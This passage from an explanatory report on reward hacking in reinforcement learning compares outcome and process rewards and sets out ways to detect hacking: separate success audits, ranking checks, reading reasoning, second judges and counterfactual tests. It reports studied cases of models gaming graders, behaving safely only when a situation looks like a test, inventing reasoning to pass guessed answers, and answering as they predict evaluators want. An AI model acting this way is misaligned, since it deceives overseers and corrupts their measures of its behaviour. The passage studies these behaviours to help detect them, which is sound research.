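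Averaging the step scores removes the reward for extra steps, but an agent that takes one useful step and stops then gets the same average as one that finishes the task. Reward redistribution avoids both problems by keeping the total reward fixed, although an agent can still earn reward by getting a favorable final verdict it doesn't deserve.

For language models that solve problems in several steps, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, compare the evidence on outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, and process reward models, which score each step. The results depend on how researchers use the scores:

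| Use | What the comparisons show |
|---|---|
| Choosing among finished solutions, or guiding a search | Process scores are often better when mistakes in the middle matter and the step scores are reliable |
| Reinforcement learning | The advantage is less clear. Outcome scores can do better, and process scores may lead to severe reward hacking |

When researchers use scores only to choose among a model's solutions, the model stays the same. A scoring error may lead to a bad choice, but it doesn't make the same mistake more likely next time. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, so solutions that the scorer wrongly rewards become more common.

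Liu and colleagues attribute the hacking to noisier process scores, possibly because too few individual steps are labeled. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often estimate a step's label by finishing the solution many times from that step and counting how often the answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which these estimates were often worse than human labels. The researchers who made the comparison proposed combining the two sources and keeping the labels on which they agree.

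There is also evidence against relying on outcomes alone. If a question has four possible answers, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and an outcome verifier rewards a correct guess as much as a careful solution. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe this as a basic weakness of RLVR, and say it can encourage guesses with invented reasoning. A reliable check of the reasoning steps would remove some of these rewards. In the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues got the same benefit by checking the final answer better, without scoring any steps.

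The size of the steps being judged therefore matters less than how easily the agent can get approval it doesn't deserve. A reliable check of the final outcome can be safer than a weak judge of every step, though checking each step reliably can catch a lucky guess. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how well it works in training, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between these checks.

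### Checking success separately

The most direct check is to measure success by a standard that is not used in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats rising reward combined with falling success as the signature of reward hacking and derives conditions under which this combination occurs.

When no automatic measure exists, people can inspect a sample of episodes. It helps to sample from the episodes that earned reward, and to keep doing so during training. In the opening example, 59 random episodes would include about three wrong approvals, compared with about 50 in 59 rewarded episodes. Even if only 5% of rewarded episodes were false successes, a random sample of 59 of them would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05.

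*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also proposes using the results of such audits to correct training. Under the right conditions, the correction both reduces accepted errors and improves correctness. Both improvements appeared in tests on contextual bandits, simple problems in which each episode is a single decision.

Checking an agent with a measure separate from its reward can still miss errors that the measure doesn't cover. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied language models in four controlled environments with hidden shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, or overstating confidence in an answer. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once a model had learned them.

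For a fairer result, the chosen reward also has to be checked with a second measure that wasn't used to choose it. If designers try hundreds of rewards and keep the one with the best success rate, as Eureka does, they also select for rewards that exploit faults in how success is measured.

### Comparing rankings with people's

Designers can also test a reward before using it by collecting some episodes and checking whether the reward ranks them as people do. CARD does a similar check with successes and failures. The comparison should use the discounted total reward that the agent will maximise, rather than the average reward per step that CARD uses. Knox's course slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list discounting as a source of misalignment, along with shaping and trial-and-error design.

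A reward can agree with people on almost every pair of episodes and still lead an agent towards the worst one. Suppose a reward ranks 99 of 100 episodes in the same order as people do, but puts the worst episode first. It disagrees with people on only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, yet an agent that maximises it will aim for the worst episode. Looking at the episodes with the highest reward is therefore more useful than calculating average agreement over all of them.

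This check covers only behaviour that has already occurred. If no agent has yet discovered that it can fool the judge with a false report, the set will contain no such episode. Repeating the comparison with new episodes during training helps, as does adding episodes that a person has deliberately made to look successful.

### Watching the agent and reading its reasoning

Watching a few episodes is enough to catch an agent that rides in circles, but this check works less well when a bad result looks like a good one. For example, some models in the train puzzles wrote their lists of names to look like logical rules, and a reader could easily mistake them for real rules.

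With language models, people can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of their runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed some of these actions. Højmark and colleagues add that stated reasoning often doesn't clearly match the final action.

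Even long and explicit reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that late in capabilities-focused training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. A model could also correctly recognise a safety test but misjudge what the test rewarded.

### Adding a second judge

If a reward requires approval from two judges, an agent has to fool both to be rewarded for a failure. Suppose each judge rejects 5% of successes and approves 5% of failures, and their errors are independent. In the opening example, about 90 of the 100 successes and 25 of the 9,900 failures pass both judges. The share of rewards given for real successes rises from 16% with one judge to 78% with two.

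If the second judge makes exactly the same errors as the first, the share stays at 16%. Two prompts to the same language model probably produce many of the same errors, and two models trained on similar text may too. A different kind of check is more likely to fail on different cases. In the train puzzles, a program that renamed the trains caught what the first program missed.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts to combine a verifier with a preference model or with a language model that checks whether a response meets the intent of the instruction. Both approaches need extra memory and computation throughout training.

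Adding the second judge to the reward lets the agent learn to exploit it too, by finding behavior that passes both judges. Keeping it out of training preserves it as an independent check, as GPT-4 was in the experiment with RED, but then it can only reveal problems, not discourage the agent from causing them.

### Changing the situation

All these checks can miss a reward that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. To find such a reward, designers can construct situations in which the right answer changes and see whether the reward changes with it.

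Suppose Alice's user wants her to hold firm until Bob offers at least 5 points. The designer can show the judge two nearly identical negotiations, one in which she accepts 2 points and one in which she accepts 8. If both get the same verdict, the judge is probably scoring her tone or whether she made a deal. The designer should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the negotiators' names or the length of their messages, and check that the verdict stays the same.

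The trained agent needs a similar test. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, but learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The reward was correct and the agent behaved correctly in every training level, so only moving the coin could reveal what it had learned.

Such tests cover only the differences that a designer thinks of. Ten details with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and the important detail may not be among the ten. Language models may also identify an unusual situation as a test. When Højmark and colleagues wrote the grader's preference directly in the prompt, some models described it as a trap and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators wanted. Partly for this reason, the researchers taught the preference through invented documents instead.
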